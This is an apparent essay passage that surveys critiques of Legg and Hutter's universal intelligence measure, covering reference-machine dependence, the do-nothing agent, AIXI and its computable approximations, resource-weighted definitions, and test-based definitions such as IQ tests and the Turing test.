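Müller proved that the walk doesn't settle down when all machines are included. There is an endless chain of machines, each of which imitates the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1, so the walk can move along the chain and never return. Müller compares this to a computer virus. Some restricted sets of machines do produce a stable result, but none is uniquely natural, because swapping the names of the strings that the machines print gives another set that is just as good. He argues that any other attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will run into the same ambiguity.

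A more modest requirement is that the chosen machine and some ordinary machine can imitate each other with short programs. Leike and Hutter calculate the length of these programs for two of their machines. One of these machines makes all agents tie if rewards count only for the first m rounds. Its programs begin with m arbitrary bits, which determine whether each of the agent's first m actions is reversed before it reaches the environment. Every pattern of reversals has the same weight, so the agent's choices don't affect its expected reward. This machine needs m extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. For an agent that lives for a thousand rounds, m is a thousand, so a limit of a few hundred bits would exclude the machine.

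The dogmatic machine is much harder to exclude. It needs only −log₂ ε extra bits to imitate the ordinary machine, or about seven when ε is 0.01. To imitate the dogmatic machine, the ordinary machine needs a description of ε and of the policy that the trap protects, and "do nothing" has one of the shortest descriptions of any policy. A limit on length would therefore stop someone from rigging the measure in favour of a complicated chess program, but could easily allow a machine that favours the do-nothing agent. Müller's approach also penalises machines for being hard to describe, so it would probably have had the same weakness even if it had worked. Leike and Hutter note that a limit on length only moves the arbitrary choice to the machine that one measures from.

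Hibbard suggests writing the environments in an ordinary programming language. He would add numerical operations, so that the environments resemble the physical world, and a minimum program length, so that a few tiny environments can't dominate the score. This probably excludes the do-nothing agent in practice, because no real language has a one-character command for "reward the agent until it moves". But the ranking of agents would still depend on the language. At eight bits per character, an environment that takes one more character in one language than in another has only 1/256 of the weight in the first. A difference of ten characters divides the weight by about 10²⁴.

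### Treating reward and punishment alike

Another repair restricts the choice of machine with a symmetry principle. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, let environments punish agents as well as reward them, with rewards from −1 to 1. Every environment then has a mirror image in which rewards and punishments are swapped. They call a machine symmetric if it assigns each environment the same complexity as its mirror image, and they show how to make any machine symmetric. In essence, they add a bit to the front of each program that determines whether rewards keep their sign.

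On such a machine, an agent that ignores its rewards scores exactly 0. The do-nothing agent behaves the same way in an environment and in its mirror image, so if it earns 0.3 in one, it loses 0.3 in the other. The two environments have equal weight, so these results cancel out. An agent that seeks punishment as skilfully as another seeks reward gets the negative of the other's score. Alexander and Hutter think a negative intelligence score should work this way.

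This is the best of the repairs, because it justifies the restriction on grounds unrelated to the do-nothing agent and still deals with that agent exactly. But an only slightly less trivial agent can take its place. Suppose an environment gives every agent 1/2 at the start and another 1/2 if it does nothing in the next round. In the mirror image, every agent loses 1/2 at the start and another 1/2 if it does nothing in the next round. If we build Hibbard's machine around this environment and then make the machine symmetric, the environment and its mirror image each have weight 1/4.

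An agent can score near the maximum by acting once if its first reward is negative and otherwise doing nothing. It earns 1 in the environment and loses 1/2 in the mirror image, and no agent can do better in either. Its score is about 1/8, and even AIXI can beat it by at most about a thousandth. Symmetry excludes agents that ignore rewards, but it doesn't exclude this agent, which responds to its first reward and ignores everything else.

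The cancellation also requires perfect symmetry. In *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence*, Alexander and Pedersen describe machines that are symmetric except for one environment and its mirror image. Their example is a Garden of Eden, which gives the agent a reward of 1 at the start and takes it away if the agent performs a forbidden action. If the garden has a one-bit program and its mirror image has a two-bit program, an agent that never does anything scores 1/4, as long as doing nothing isn't forbidden.

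An agent that performs the forbidden action 1% of the time scores 0, and so does one that performs it 99% of the time, because over infinitely many rounds both are certain to perform it eventually. Alexander and Pedersen think the first is clearly better, and they propose a measure that uses infinitely small numbers to distinguish the two.

### Whether simple environments should count for more

Some critics object to weighting environments by simplicity at all, whichever machine is used to measure it. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome the attempt to define intelligence by how well an agent decides in many environments, but reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They say that "simplicity" is vague and that people mean very different things by it. They also know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler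 environments are more likely to be real. Complex things such as galaxies and families exist, as do the elementary particles they are made of.

Kolmogorov complexity is exact once the machine is fixed, but anyone can make a favourite environment simple by choosing the machine, so the charge of vagueness is half right. The other charge is harder to answer. Legg argues that complex environments must eventually get less weight, but it doesn't follow that the simplest should get the most. The weights could rise with program length up to a million bits and only then begin to fall.

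Hibbard also doubts that Occam's razor applies to universal intelligence. In Solomonoff induction, each program is a possible explanation of the data, so it makes sense to prefer short ones. Universal intelligence instead uses programs as the environments in which an agent is tested. Longer programs are harder tests, so they should arguably count for more. Hibbard's finite version of the measure, which sets a minimum and a maximum size for environments, can give them more weight.

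Dominitz and Manski describe universal intelligence as a case of Bayesian decision theory, which averages results over a probability distribution. They also discuss two rules that need no probabilities and so would do without the weights. The first scores a policy by its worst result, and the second by its greatest regret, which is the largest gap between what the policy earns in some environment and what the best policy would have earned there.

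Neither the worst result nor the greatest regret can rank agents across all computable environments, so the do-nothing agent ties with AIXI under both rules. Some environments give no reward, so every policy's worst result is 0. Others give the full reward only if the agent's first thousand actions match a particular sequence. For any policy, including one that acts at random, there is a sequence it is almost certain not to match, so its greatest regret is as close to 1 as we like.

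Dominitz and Manski would blame the range of environments. They suggest that intelligence might be a general ability to work out which situations are realistic possibilities. If someone considers too many possibilities, they argue, bad choices will wrongly seem defensible. This fits Leike and Hutter's theorem very well, since the do-nothing agent is Pareto optimal only because some conceivable environment rewards it. But we would then have to choose a set of environments instead of a machine, and Dominitz and Manski admit that calling for a "realistic" set moves the vagueness from the word "intelligence" to the word "realistic".

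In *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, Bennett (2022) argues that an agent should choose the weakest hypothesis that fits its examples, rather than the shortest, because the weakest will be useful for the widest range of tasks. A hypothesis is weak in this sense if it applies to many cases. The rules of chess and a list of the games someone has watched both fit those games, but each rule applies to all of them, while each entry in the list applies to only one. Bennett proves that, within his framework, maximising weakness is necessary and sufficient for maximising intelligence, and that minimising length isn't necessary. In his experiments, choosing weak hypotheses also worked substantially better than choosing short ones.

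Bennett traces the trouble with AIXI to the reference machine, which acts as an interpreter between the agent and the world. If AIXI and the examiner use different interpreters, they are in effect dealing with different realities. He therefore treats the agent as part of the world, so that the universe itself is the only machine. This removes the mismatch, but one may still have to choose how finely to divide up the world, because the weakness of a hypothesis is measured by counting the cases it covers, and the count depends on that division. Bennett can say that an agent's physical makeup settles the choice. The measure would then depend on the agent's body instead of a reference machine, which is easier to defend but still not universal.

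### Accepting that the measure is relative

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of machine. Alexander and Hutter suggest that this might be an advantage, because there may be many kinds of intelligence. For example, to measure intelligence at chess, one could choose a machine on which environments involving chess have the shortest programs. Deep Blue would then get a high score, which it doesn't get under the original measure.

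If we accept this, the do-nothing agent is no longer a counterexample. It is highly intelligent relative to a machine that nobody has a reason to use, much as a stone is very fast relative to the right spaceship. But while physicists can convert a speed between reference frames with a simple formula, no such formula converts an agent's score on one machine into its score on another, because you can't tell from the score which environments it came from.

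Anyone who uses the measure has to choose a machine, and so far the main reason for rejecting the strange ones is that they give absurd rankings. We have to know already that a do-nothing agent isn't intelligent in order to choose a machine that ranks it low. Hibbard similarly says that a definition of intelligence ultimately depends on intuitions we develop by using our minds in the physical world. We can use the formula to extend those intuitions to agents that we find hard to judge, but not to explain why the do-nothing agent should rank near the bottom.

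## Whether a definition must count the cost of computation

A sensible reference machine would keep the do-nothing agent near the bottom of the scale, but AIXI would still be at the top, and no computer can run it. Some critics think that this alone refutes the definition:

1. Intelligence is useful.
2. The agent that the definition ranks as most intelligent is useless, because no computer can run it.
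3. So the definition is wrong.

This counterexample doesn't need a strange machine, since AIXI gets the top score on any machine that it shares with the measure.

### Whether the top agent has to be useful

The first premise is true of the intelligent things we know, such as people and dogs. But a quality can be useful in every amount we can get and still be useless at its extreme. A heat engine reaches the greatest efficiency that physics allows only if it runs infinitely slowly, so it would produce no power and couldn't move a car. Engineers still accept this definition of efficiency because extra efficiency is useful in the engines they can build.

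The comparison is slightly too favorable to universal intelligence. An engineer can measure a real engine's efficiency and compare it with the ideal, which depends on just two temperatures. Nobody can make the same comparison for an agent, because neither AIXI nor the measure of universal intelligence is computable, as Genewein and colleagues acknowledge.

The second premise is true in the sense that nobody can run AIXI, but it doesn't follow that AIXI would achieve nothing if somebody could. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter imagines AIXI learning chess with no feedback except wins and losses. He expects it to make many illegal moves at first, work out the rules from its defeats, and eventually beat every grandmaster.

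The guarantees Hutter can prove are much weaker. When AIXI predicts a sequence of complexity K and looks only one round ahead, his upper bound on its mistakes is roughly 2^K, or about 10¹⁵ for K = 50. The corresponding bound for Solomonoff induction grows only in proportion to K. Hutter says AIXI would not be good enough for realistic applications if it made roughly 2^K mistakes. He strongly feels that it makes far fewer, but admits his arguments for this are weak.

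Legg and Hutter stress that they have offered a definition, not a practical test, and defend it with their comparison to randomness. This is a good answer to anyone who demands that a definition be easy to apply. It is a weaker answer to the charge of uselessness, because nobody expects to use a perfectly random sequence for anything, whereas Legg and Hutter want to build powerful machines. Someone with that aim needs to know how close a real machine can get to AIXI and how much computation that would take.

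### Versions of AIXI that a computer can run

Hutter proposed a computable version, AIXItl, in which t limits computing time per round and l limits program length. It first searches proofs up to a chosen length to find programs of at most l bits that provably never overestimate their future reward. In each round it runs all of these programs for t steps. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward that will follow, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. Without the proofs, a program could have its action chosen every round by inflating its estimate.

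Ideally, an agent would run in time t and be at least as intelligent as every other program that runs in time t. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Hutter says such an agent may not exist, and settles for one that needs c × t steps per round, where the constant c is 2^l because there are about 2^l programs to run.

That constant is enormous even for short programs. A 100-bit program is about as long as thirteen typed characters, and there are about 10³⁰ programs of that length. If each took a microsecond to run, AIXItl could need three million times the age of the universe to choose one action. Hutter has called AIXItl superior to any other agent with the same limits, but AIXItl itself exceeds the time limit.

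Theorists are still working out what such versions can achieve. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXItl provably converges to AIXI under certain conditions, depending on the strength of its proof system. It also cites a method that chooses actions almost as good as AIXI's but is computable only in the limit. A program using it keeps revising its choice and eventually settles on a good one, but nobody can tell when it has settled.

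Critics have also asked for a single working system based on AIXI. Joel Veness and colleagues described one in *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009). *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), a shorter paper by Veness, Ng, Hutter and Silver, presents the system as the first demonstration that one can build a practical agent from the theory.

Their agent replaces each of AIXI's two parts with one that needs less computation. Its predictor uses only models in which the next bit depends on a limited number of recent bits. Each model is a tree that determines how far back to look in each situation, and simpler trees get more weight. With a limit of five bits there are 458,330 such trees, but context tree weighting, a method from data compression, averages all their predictions by updating only six nodes for each new bit. The planner simulates a random sample of possible futures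 rather than examining all of them, and it tries an action more often if that action has done well so far.

In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter reports that the same agent learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and Kuhn poker (poker with only three cards) by trial and error, without being told the rules. He writes that this finally muted the criticism that the theory was only a theory.

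It does counter the claim that nothing useful could come of AIXI, but it is weaker evidence for the definition, because this agent lacks most of what made AIXI the ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable environment, while this agent can't directly represent a rule that depends on an event just outside its memory. Learning three small games is also little evidence of how it would score across all environments.

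The approach doesn't seem to have gone much further. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) still calls practical approximations a key area of interest and cites 2011 work by Veness and colleagues. Genewein and colleagues list much more impressive recent achievements, such as translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. These came from large neural networks, whose designers didn't start from AIXI's equation.

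### A guarantee for the long run

*Mathematical definition of "intelligence" (abbreviated version)* (Smith, 2006) counts the time an agent takes. In each of its intelligence tests, one program sets problems and another scores the answers. The agent can submit several answers to a problem before it moves on to the next. Its intelligence on the test is its total score as a function of time, so an agent that takes twice as long over each problem gets through only half as many in the same time. In Legg and Hutter's measure, by contrast, the environment doesn't change while the agent thinks, however long that takes.

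The scoring program has to be fast, so Smith's paper allows only problems whose answers are quick to check, though finding those answers can be slow. One of Smith's examples is to find a factor of 9797, which takes some searching, but checking that 97 is a factor takes only one division. Legg and Hutter wrongly say that Smith allows only problems that a computer can *solve* quickly, and object that an agent able to solve harder ones would surely be more intelligent.

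Smith then describes an agent that, in the long run, is as intelligent as any competitor on every test. It spends half its time answering problems with the best program it has found so far, and the other half trying new programs on problems it has already seen. It switches whenever a new program would have earned a higher expected score. If a competitor's program keeps doing better, the agent eventually finds that program or one just as good. Smith proves that the agent's expected total score at least matches the competitor's in the long run, and that the agent uses at most a constant factor more time. By gradually spending less time on the search, the agent can bring that factor as close to 1 as we like.

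No agent could guarantee a perfect score. For example, a test could require an agent to guess one coin toss in the first round, two in the second and so on, and give a point for each round in which the agent guesses every toss correctly. The possible score has no upper limit, but any agent's expected total over infinitely many rounds is at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which equals one point. Smith therefore compares his agent with competitors rather than with a perfect score.

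The time it takes to catch up with a competitor doubles with every bit of the competitor's program. Testing a billion programs a second for a year would cover those of up to about 54 bits, which is less than seven typed characters. A computer a thousand times faster would add only ten bits. Smith admits the result is "not terribly useful" in practice, but he argues that no method can do much better in the worst case. A fast way to find the best program could also be used to find the program that decrypts a secret message, and so break ciphers that cryptographers believe to be secure.

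The guarantee is almost useless to a finite user because it concerns only the limit. An agent that does nothing for a trillion years and then starts Smith's search has the same guarantee, because the delay makes no difference in the long run as long as more points can always be earned on a test. No one could observe this agent long enough to distinguish it from the do-nothing agent.

Smith says that final competence is what matters. Human babies are less competent than most newborn animals, yet we call humans intelligent because of what they can eventually do. He also suggests that human intelligence works much like his agent, citing how people forget old skills and improve with practice, though he grants that no single piece of this evidence is very convincing. But children overtake animals within a few years, and they couldn't do so by trying all programs in turn. Counting computation time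 therefore doesn't exclude useless agents if the definition measures only performance in the limit.

### A machine that looks up its conversation

Ned Block's lookup machine, described in 1981, has the opposite fault, because it answers at once without any thought. Its programmers first write down every possible conversation, up to some length, in which one side always replies sensibly. When the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and types the next line. Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, since all the intelligence it showed belonged to its programmers.

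We can estimate how large the table would have to be. Suppose the judge sends ten messages of 100 characters each. Written English contains about one bit of information per character, so there are about 2¹⁰⁰ likely messages. The table needs a reply to every likely series of messages, and by the tenth message there are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of these, or 10³⁰¹. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even if each reply took up only one atom, there would not be enough atoms to store the replies to the third message.

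At Shannon's lowest estimate, 0.6 bits per character, this would not happen until the fifth message. But a judge could also type nonsense, and then the first message would already be too much, because 26 letters and a space make about 10¹⁴³ strings of 100 characters.

This should reassure anyone who only wants to measure real machines. A real machine that can hold a long conversation on any subject can't be relying on a complete table, so it must work out at least some of its replies. But Block's argument was about what intelligence is, and for that purpose a machine that relies on a complete table only has to be conceivable.

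A finite table can also come within 0.02 of AIXI's score on Legg and Hutter's measure. Leike and Hutter prove a similar result for their version with discounted rewards (Theorem 11). If k is large enough, an agent that looks up AIXI's first k actions in a table can score as close to AIXI as we like.

If each reward counts for 5% less than the one before, the agent needs to copy AIXI for 90 rounds to come within 0.01 of its score. With only four possible combinations of observation and reward in each round, the table has about 5 × 10⁵³ entries, or nearly 4,000 for every atom in the Earth. The theorem proves only that the table exists, and somebody would have to know what AIXI would do to fill it in.

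The table is a finite list, so an ordinary program can store and follow it. The second premise of the uselessness argument, that AIXI is useless because it isn't computable, is therefore wrong about the cause. Computable agents can score arbitrarily close to AIXI and still be far too big to build. The measure doesn't lower their scores for the time or memory they use.

### Dividing by resources

The obvious remedy is to count the resources an agent uses. *What is Intelligence?*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a working definition for the institute that does this. It starts from Legg and Hutter's informal definition and imagines two agents that are equally good at getting what they want, although one uses far more resources. The agent that uses fewer seems to be acting more intelligently. MIRI therefore suggests that intelligence is "optimization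 power divided by resources used", an idea it credits to Yudkowsky, who helped to found the institute and called the idea efficient cross-domain optimization.

This deals with both AIXI and the table. AIXI scores zero because it would need unlimited resources, and the table scores close to zero because it is so large.

The ratio also favours agents that do almost nothing, because they use almost no computation. In the toy universe of three environments, the agent that always chose "up" scored 0.75 and the learner scored 0.8375. If the first uses one step of computation per round and the learner uses 100, dividing by the number of steps leaves the first with 0.75 and the learner with about 0.0084. By this measure, the first is about 90 times as intelligent as the learner. Under a dogmatic prior, where doing nothing already scores near the maximum, dividing by resources would increase the do-nothing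 agent's lead.

A defender could give credit only for doing better than chance. The random agent scored 0.6875, so the agent that always chooses "up" beats it by 0.0625 and the learner beats it by 0.15. Dividing these gains by steps still puts the agent that always chooses "up" about 40 times ahead. A thermostat would also come out ahead, because it does its one job well with hardly any computation. MIRI's definition does require success across many domains, and MIRI calls it imprecise. In a footnote, MIRI suggests a "penalty for resource use", which needn't mean division, but then someone has to decide how much extra computation a given gain in performance justifies.

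Ben Goertzel's efficient pragmatic general intelligence, recommended in the same footnote, is more precise. It weights environments and goals by how much they matter in practice, so it doesn't have to favour the simplest ones. In outline, it divides the agent's success at each goal by the resources used on that goal, then adds up the weighted results.

Dividing each goal's value by the number of steps taken to achieve it, before adding up the results, gives hard problems very little weight. Suppose an agent achieves two equally important goals, one in a single step and the other in a thousand. The first adds a thousand times as much to its score as the second. If the second can't be achieved any faster, the agent loses almost nothing by giving up on it, even though it may be the problem we wanted an intelligent agent to solve.

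Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, has proposed a measure that doesn't divide by resources. It depends on how rarely a program chosen at random, with shorter programs more likely, would do at least as well as the agent:

score = −log₂ (probability that a random program does at least as well).

If one random program in a million does as well as the agent, the agent's score is about 20 bits. In a bounded version, both the agent and the random programs have to choose each action within a time limit. The do-nothing agent would score close to zero on an ordinary reference machine, because a large share of programs would do at least as well.

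A time limit also excludes the giant tables and AIXI. On a Turing machine, a program that gets a million steps per action can move at most a million places along its tape each round, so it could never reach most of a table with 5 × 10⁵³ entries. The top agent is then the best program that keeps to the limit. Someone who had that program could run it, but finding it may require a search much like Smith's.

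| | AIXI | Giant lookup table | Very cheap, simple agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No charge for resources | highest score | close to the highest | low on ordinary machines |
| Success divided by resources | zero | close to zero | can be very high |
| Fixed limit on resources | excluded | excluded | low on ordinary machines |

Legg and Hutter instead suggest counting the computation that an *environment* needs. Their measure treats an environment as simple if its program is short, no matter how long the program takes to run. To make the measure computable, they suggest replacing Kolmogorov complexity with an alternative such as Leonid Levin's Kt, which adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length. A 100-bit program that runs for 2⁵⁰ steps would then have a complexity of 150 bits. This would help with building a test, but it would not penalize an agent that looks up its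 answers in a giant table.

### Intelligence or economy

Legg and Hutter think that a definition of intelligence should not include resource limits, because they are "either superfluous, or wrong". If every possible machine has limited resources, the definition doesn't need to mention the limits. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to say that the machines built with it weren't intelligent. They add that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. They consider getting the most intelligence out of a given amount of computation a key goal of artificial intelligence research, but not part of what intelligence means.

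The rat is a good argument against dividing by resources, and falling prices are another. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware multiplies the amount of computation a dollar buys by about 1.5 each year. If we measured resources in dollars, a program that nobody touched would become nearly 58 times as intelligent in ten years while giving exactly the same answers. The program would only have become cheaper to run, which is a different property from intelligence. Counting steps instead of dollars avoids this problem, but it doesn't help with the rat.

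The argument that limits on computation are unnecessary is less convincing. A limit doesn't change how real agents rank against one another, but it does change which agent ranks highest. Without a limit, that agent is Legg and Hutter's ideal, which no machine can run. Anyone who takes it as a target has to work out separately which of its abilities a real machine could have.

We consider some of the resources people use when we judge their intelligence. If two students solve the same puzzle, one in a minute and the other in a week, most of us would call the first more intelligent, but how much each had eaten wouldn't matter. We also admire someone who learns from two examples what others learn from fifty. Universal intelligence already favors such learners, since slow learners miss out on reward. François Chollet's measure of intelligence takes experience and prior knowledge into account,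 rather than computation, and gives less credit to those who need more of them.

Thinking time can be counted in a similar way if the environment doesn't wait for the agent. Each round could last a fixed time, and an agent that hadn't answered by the end would be treated as having done nothing in that round. This would require choosing the length of a round, and a separate limit on memory to constrain lookup tables that answer fast enough. But a slow agent would lose reward only where speed matters, and no agent would gain reward just for using little computation. AIXI would still be computing its first move when the last round ended, so it would score the same as an agent that does nothing.

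## Defining intelligence by a test, and the simple programs that pass

Some people would define intelligence as whatever a test measures. Examiners set the tasks and the time limits, and nobody has to choose a reference machine or average over infinitely many environments.

### Replacing a definition with a procedure

Percy Bridgman set out the theory behind this approach, operationalism, in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927). Einstein had shown that calling two distant events simultaneous has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to compare clocks in the two places. Bridgman concluded that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". For Bridgman, length is what one finds by laying a ruler along an object and counting, and there is no further fact about length that this measurement could get wrong.

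The psychologist Edwin Boring had treated intelligence in much this way four years earlier, during a public quarrel about testing. The First World War brought the first widespread use of intelligence tests, on American soldiers. According to the website History Matters, the journalist Walter Lippmann attacked the army's tests in six magazine essays. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, Lippmann (1922) warned that a numerical score looks like a reading from a ruler or scales, although people had learned to isolate length and weight from an object's other properties. In another essay, *The Reliability of Intelligence Tests*, he imagined asking a committee for a one-hour test of everyone's athletic capacity for their whole careers.

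"Intelligence is what the tests test" comes from Boring's *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923). Boring called this a narrow definition and a point of departure, to be kept only until further observation let psychologists extend it, though people often quote it as if it were a boast. He began with facts that anyone could check. People who retake a test get nearly the same score, and a different test puts them in roughly the same order.

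In 1950, Alan Turing similarly replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too vague to be worth discussing, with the conversation game now called the Turing test. According to Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues in *Turing Tests with Turing Machines*, he wanted to show that people can recognise intelligence from behaviour without first settling what thinking or consciousness is.

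Defining intelligence by a test is attractive because anyone can count correct answers, while nobody can calculate the universal intelligence of a dog or a chatbot. Two examiners with the same test and answer key will give the same mark, even if they disagree about everything else to do with the mind.

### Which tests, and how many intelligences

To use Boring's definition, one has to know which tests are intelligence tests. If they are the tests that measure intelligence, the definition is circular. Listing the tests by name avoids the circularity, but then nothing in the definition explains why those tests are on the list and an eyesight test, for example, is not.

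Boring had a better answer. Most intelligence tests combine smaller tests, of arithmetic or verbal reasoning for example, and people who do well on one tend to do well on the others. He took intelligence to be the "common factor" behind these correlations. That gives a reason to leave out the eyesight test, but it also redefines intelligence as whatever explains the correlations, with a test score as evidence of it.

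Researchers also have to find the correlations separately for each kind of examinee. Boring wrote that nobody could count a maze as a test of an animal's intelligence until observation had shown the necessary correlation.

Bridgman's theory equates a concept with the procedure for measuring it, so it also implies that length measured with a ruler is strictly a different concept from length measured with light. Bridgman accepted this. It causes little trouble in physics because the two lengths agree closely wherever people can measure both, but intelligence tests agree only roughly. A strict operationalist would have to say that each new edition of a test measures something new, and so couldn't say that it measures intelligence better than the last edition, even if the only change was to correct a misprint in the answer key.

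Boring's definition can also fail people whose intelligence nobody doubts. Most tests have time limits, which he defended by comparing intelligence to power in physics, the amount of work done in a given time. But Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, point out that Stephen Hawking's very limited means of output would have severely hindered him on conventional tests. Under Boring's definition, a low score would mean that Hawking had little intelligence, even though the test had mostly measured how fast he could communicate.

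Turing acknowledged a similar gap in his game. He granted that a machine might lose because it thought very differently from us, but said this needn't worry us if a machine could play well. Losing therefore doesn't show that a machine is unintelligent, whereas a definition should also tell us what is *not* intelligent. Hernández-Orallo, in *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test*, notes that people only later began to call the game a test and argue about whether passing it was necessary or sufficient for intelligence. Block's lookup machine is the standard argument that it isn't sufficient. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, add that the game measures humanity rather than intelligence and gives no score.

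### A student project with an average IQ

Block's machine would need more atoms than the universe contains, but a program that passes a fixed written test can be tiny. The answer key to forty questions with five choices each fits into 12 bytes. The usual defence is to keep examinees from seeing the questions in advance, which rules out the answer key but not a slightly longer program.

*A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a program of about 960 lines of code. The program came out of an undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester, according to *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012). It searches each question for keywords that identify its type, then applies a fixed rule for that type.

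If a question contains words such as "next" and "sequence", for example, the program checks whether the numbers fit one of a few familiar patterns, such as adding or multiplying by a constant. One of these patterns is a hybrid of the Fibonacci series, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Given 0, 1, 3, 6, 11, 19, the program can find that the differences are Fibonacci numbers and answer 32. Another type of question asks for two letters that complete the words "ma", "fa" and "chara". The program tries one ending after another against a list of 25,143 words until it finds "de".

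The program could handle almost no other types of question. Sanghi and Dowe discussed rules for number grids, codes, directions and comparisons but hadn't yet written them, and the program couldn't process pictures. When it couldn't handle a question with n possible answers, they gave it 1/n of a mark, the average score from guessing.

| Test | Program's score | Human average |
| --- | --- | --- |
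| A.C.E. I.Q. Test | 108 | 100 |
| Eight tests by Hans Eysenck | 95 to 112.5 | 90–110 |
| I.Q. Test Labs | 59 | 80–120 |
| Testedich.de | 84 | 100 |
| I.Q. Test from Norway | 60 | 100 |
| Average of all twelve | 96.27 | 92–108 |

The overall average slightly overstates the program's performance because Eysenck's eight tests make up two thirds of the total. If they counted as one test, the average would fall to about 83. Sanghi and Dowe also retyped most of the questions into a form the program could read, whereas interpreting the questions is part of the work for a human examinee. They expected a better parser to reduce or remove the need for retyping.

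Still, the program, a trivial agent that fits easily on a floppy disk, scored within or above the average human range on nine of the twelve tests. It did not understand any of the words, and Sanghi and Dowe say that a small change in a question's format could make a program that looked only for set phrases fail.

A strict operationalist would see nothing odd in the same program scoring 59 on one test and 112.5 on another, since each test defines its own kind of intelligence. Sanghi and Dowe say that some people might conclude that the program is intelligent. Their other explanation is that IQ tests are easy to automate because giving one takes so little intelligence. The examiner reads out questions with known answers, whereas a judge in Turing's game can react to what the machine has just said. They suggest that judging the game well might be a harder test of intelligence, and that judging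 the judges might be harder still.

A report in Spanish, *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011), calls the experiment the first empirical demonstration that IQ tests are not valid for machines. This natural conclusion assumes that the program isn't intelligent. Test scores can't establish that, but we know it because we can read the program's code and see how little it does. Someone who believed that intelligence is what the tests test would have to accept the program as a mind of roughly average ability.

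### Why the same score tells us less about a machine

An IQ test samples only a few skills, but psychologists can learn a lot from it because in people those skills correlate with many others. Someone who is good at completing number series will probably also be good at following an argument. The Perl program has hardly any other abilities, so the same score is almost useless for predicting what else it can do.

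Dowe and Hernández-Orallo argue that this problem is general. Psychologists judge a question's difficulty by how many people get it wrong, and they find the common factor from correlations across a population. But there is no natural population of machines, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo doubt that we can even speak of an average machine. Programmers can also build a machine that fails the easy questions and gets the hard ones right.

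They were replying to a challenge from Douglas Detterman, who edited the journal *Intelligence*. In 2011 he had offered to assemble a battery of tests to measure the IQ of Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* He would call a machine "truly intelligent" only if it passed without its programmers knowing the types of question in advance.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo were sure that Detterman's colleagues could find questions that the average person could answer but the Perl program couldn't. Programmers would then improve the program, the psychologists would have to find new questions, and so on. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo compared this cycle to CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Reading the letters takes almost no thought and reveals little about a person's intelligence, so it was useful as a test only because machines were bad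 at it.

### Questions derived from mathematics

If difficulty can't be measured against a population, it might be derived from a theory. In 1998 Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado generated series of letters for the C-test and measured their complexity by Levin's Kt, which takes running time into account. The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12. It alternates between a, z, y, x and a, c, e, so the next letter is g.

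The test's designers kept only series for which no rival pattern of similar complexity fits every letter. This removes most of the ambiguity that lets somebody continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 58, and it makes the choice of reference machine matter less. The questions ranged in complexity from 7 to 14, because easier ones looked trivial and harder ones were hard even for the designers. People's results correlated strongly with their IQ scores, though Dowe and Hernández-Orallo describe the experimental procedure as amateur.

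The Perl program scored slightly better than people on the C-test, which had seemed to give Boring's definition the theory it lacked. The complexity of a series measures how much a program needs in order to produce it from scratch, not how hard the series is for a solver whose programmer has already built in the right kind of pattern.

This counterexample refutes the C-test as a definition of intelligence. It doesn't refute the idea behind the test, that intelligence is the ability to find the pattern in *any* series, because the Perl program can recognize only a handful of patterns and would fail on nearly all the others.

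### An exam that adapts to the examinee

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe then tried to turn universal intelligence into a test that would work for any person, animal or machine. They saw that they couldn't simply sample environments by the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula, because the examinee would meet the same few over and over. By their estimate, about 16 environments of complexity 4 or less would carry around 95% of the weight.

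They put two conditions on the environments. Each must be balanced, meaning that rewards range from −1 to 1 and an agent that acts at random has an expected total reward of 0. Each must also be reward-sensitive, meaning that whatever has happened so far, the agent's next few actions can still affect its reward.

The second condition excludes the environments that Hibbard, and later Leike and Hutter, used to rank the do-nothing agent near the top, because in both an agent that acts once can never earn anything again. It also excludes much of real life, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe note that many board games violate it, since a player can reach a position in which every move loses.

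The do-nothing agent can still succeed in an environment that gives a reward of 1 for doing nothing and −1 for acting in every round. If those are the only two choices, this environment meets both conditions. The test never repeats an environment, so a single one like this can't dominate the score. But a strange enough reference machine could supply thousands of slightly different versions.

Balance doesn't exclude such an agent either, because it protects only against random behaviour. In one of Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's examples, a robot earns a reward by pressing the button under a white ball and loses one by pressing the button under a black ball. The balls' positions vary, but the black ball is never above the first button and the white ball is there half the time. A robot that presses buttons at random averages 0, while one that always presses the first button averages 0.5 without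 looking at the balls.

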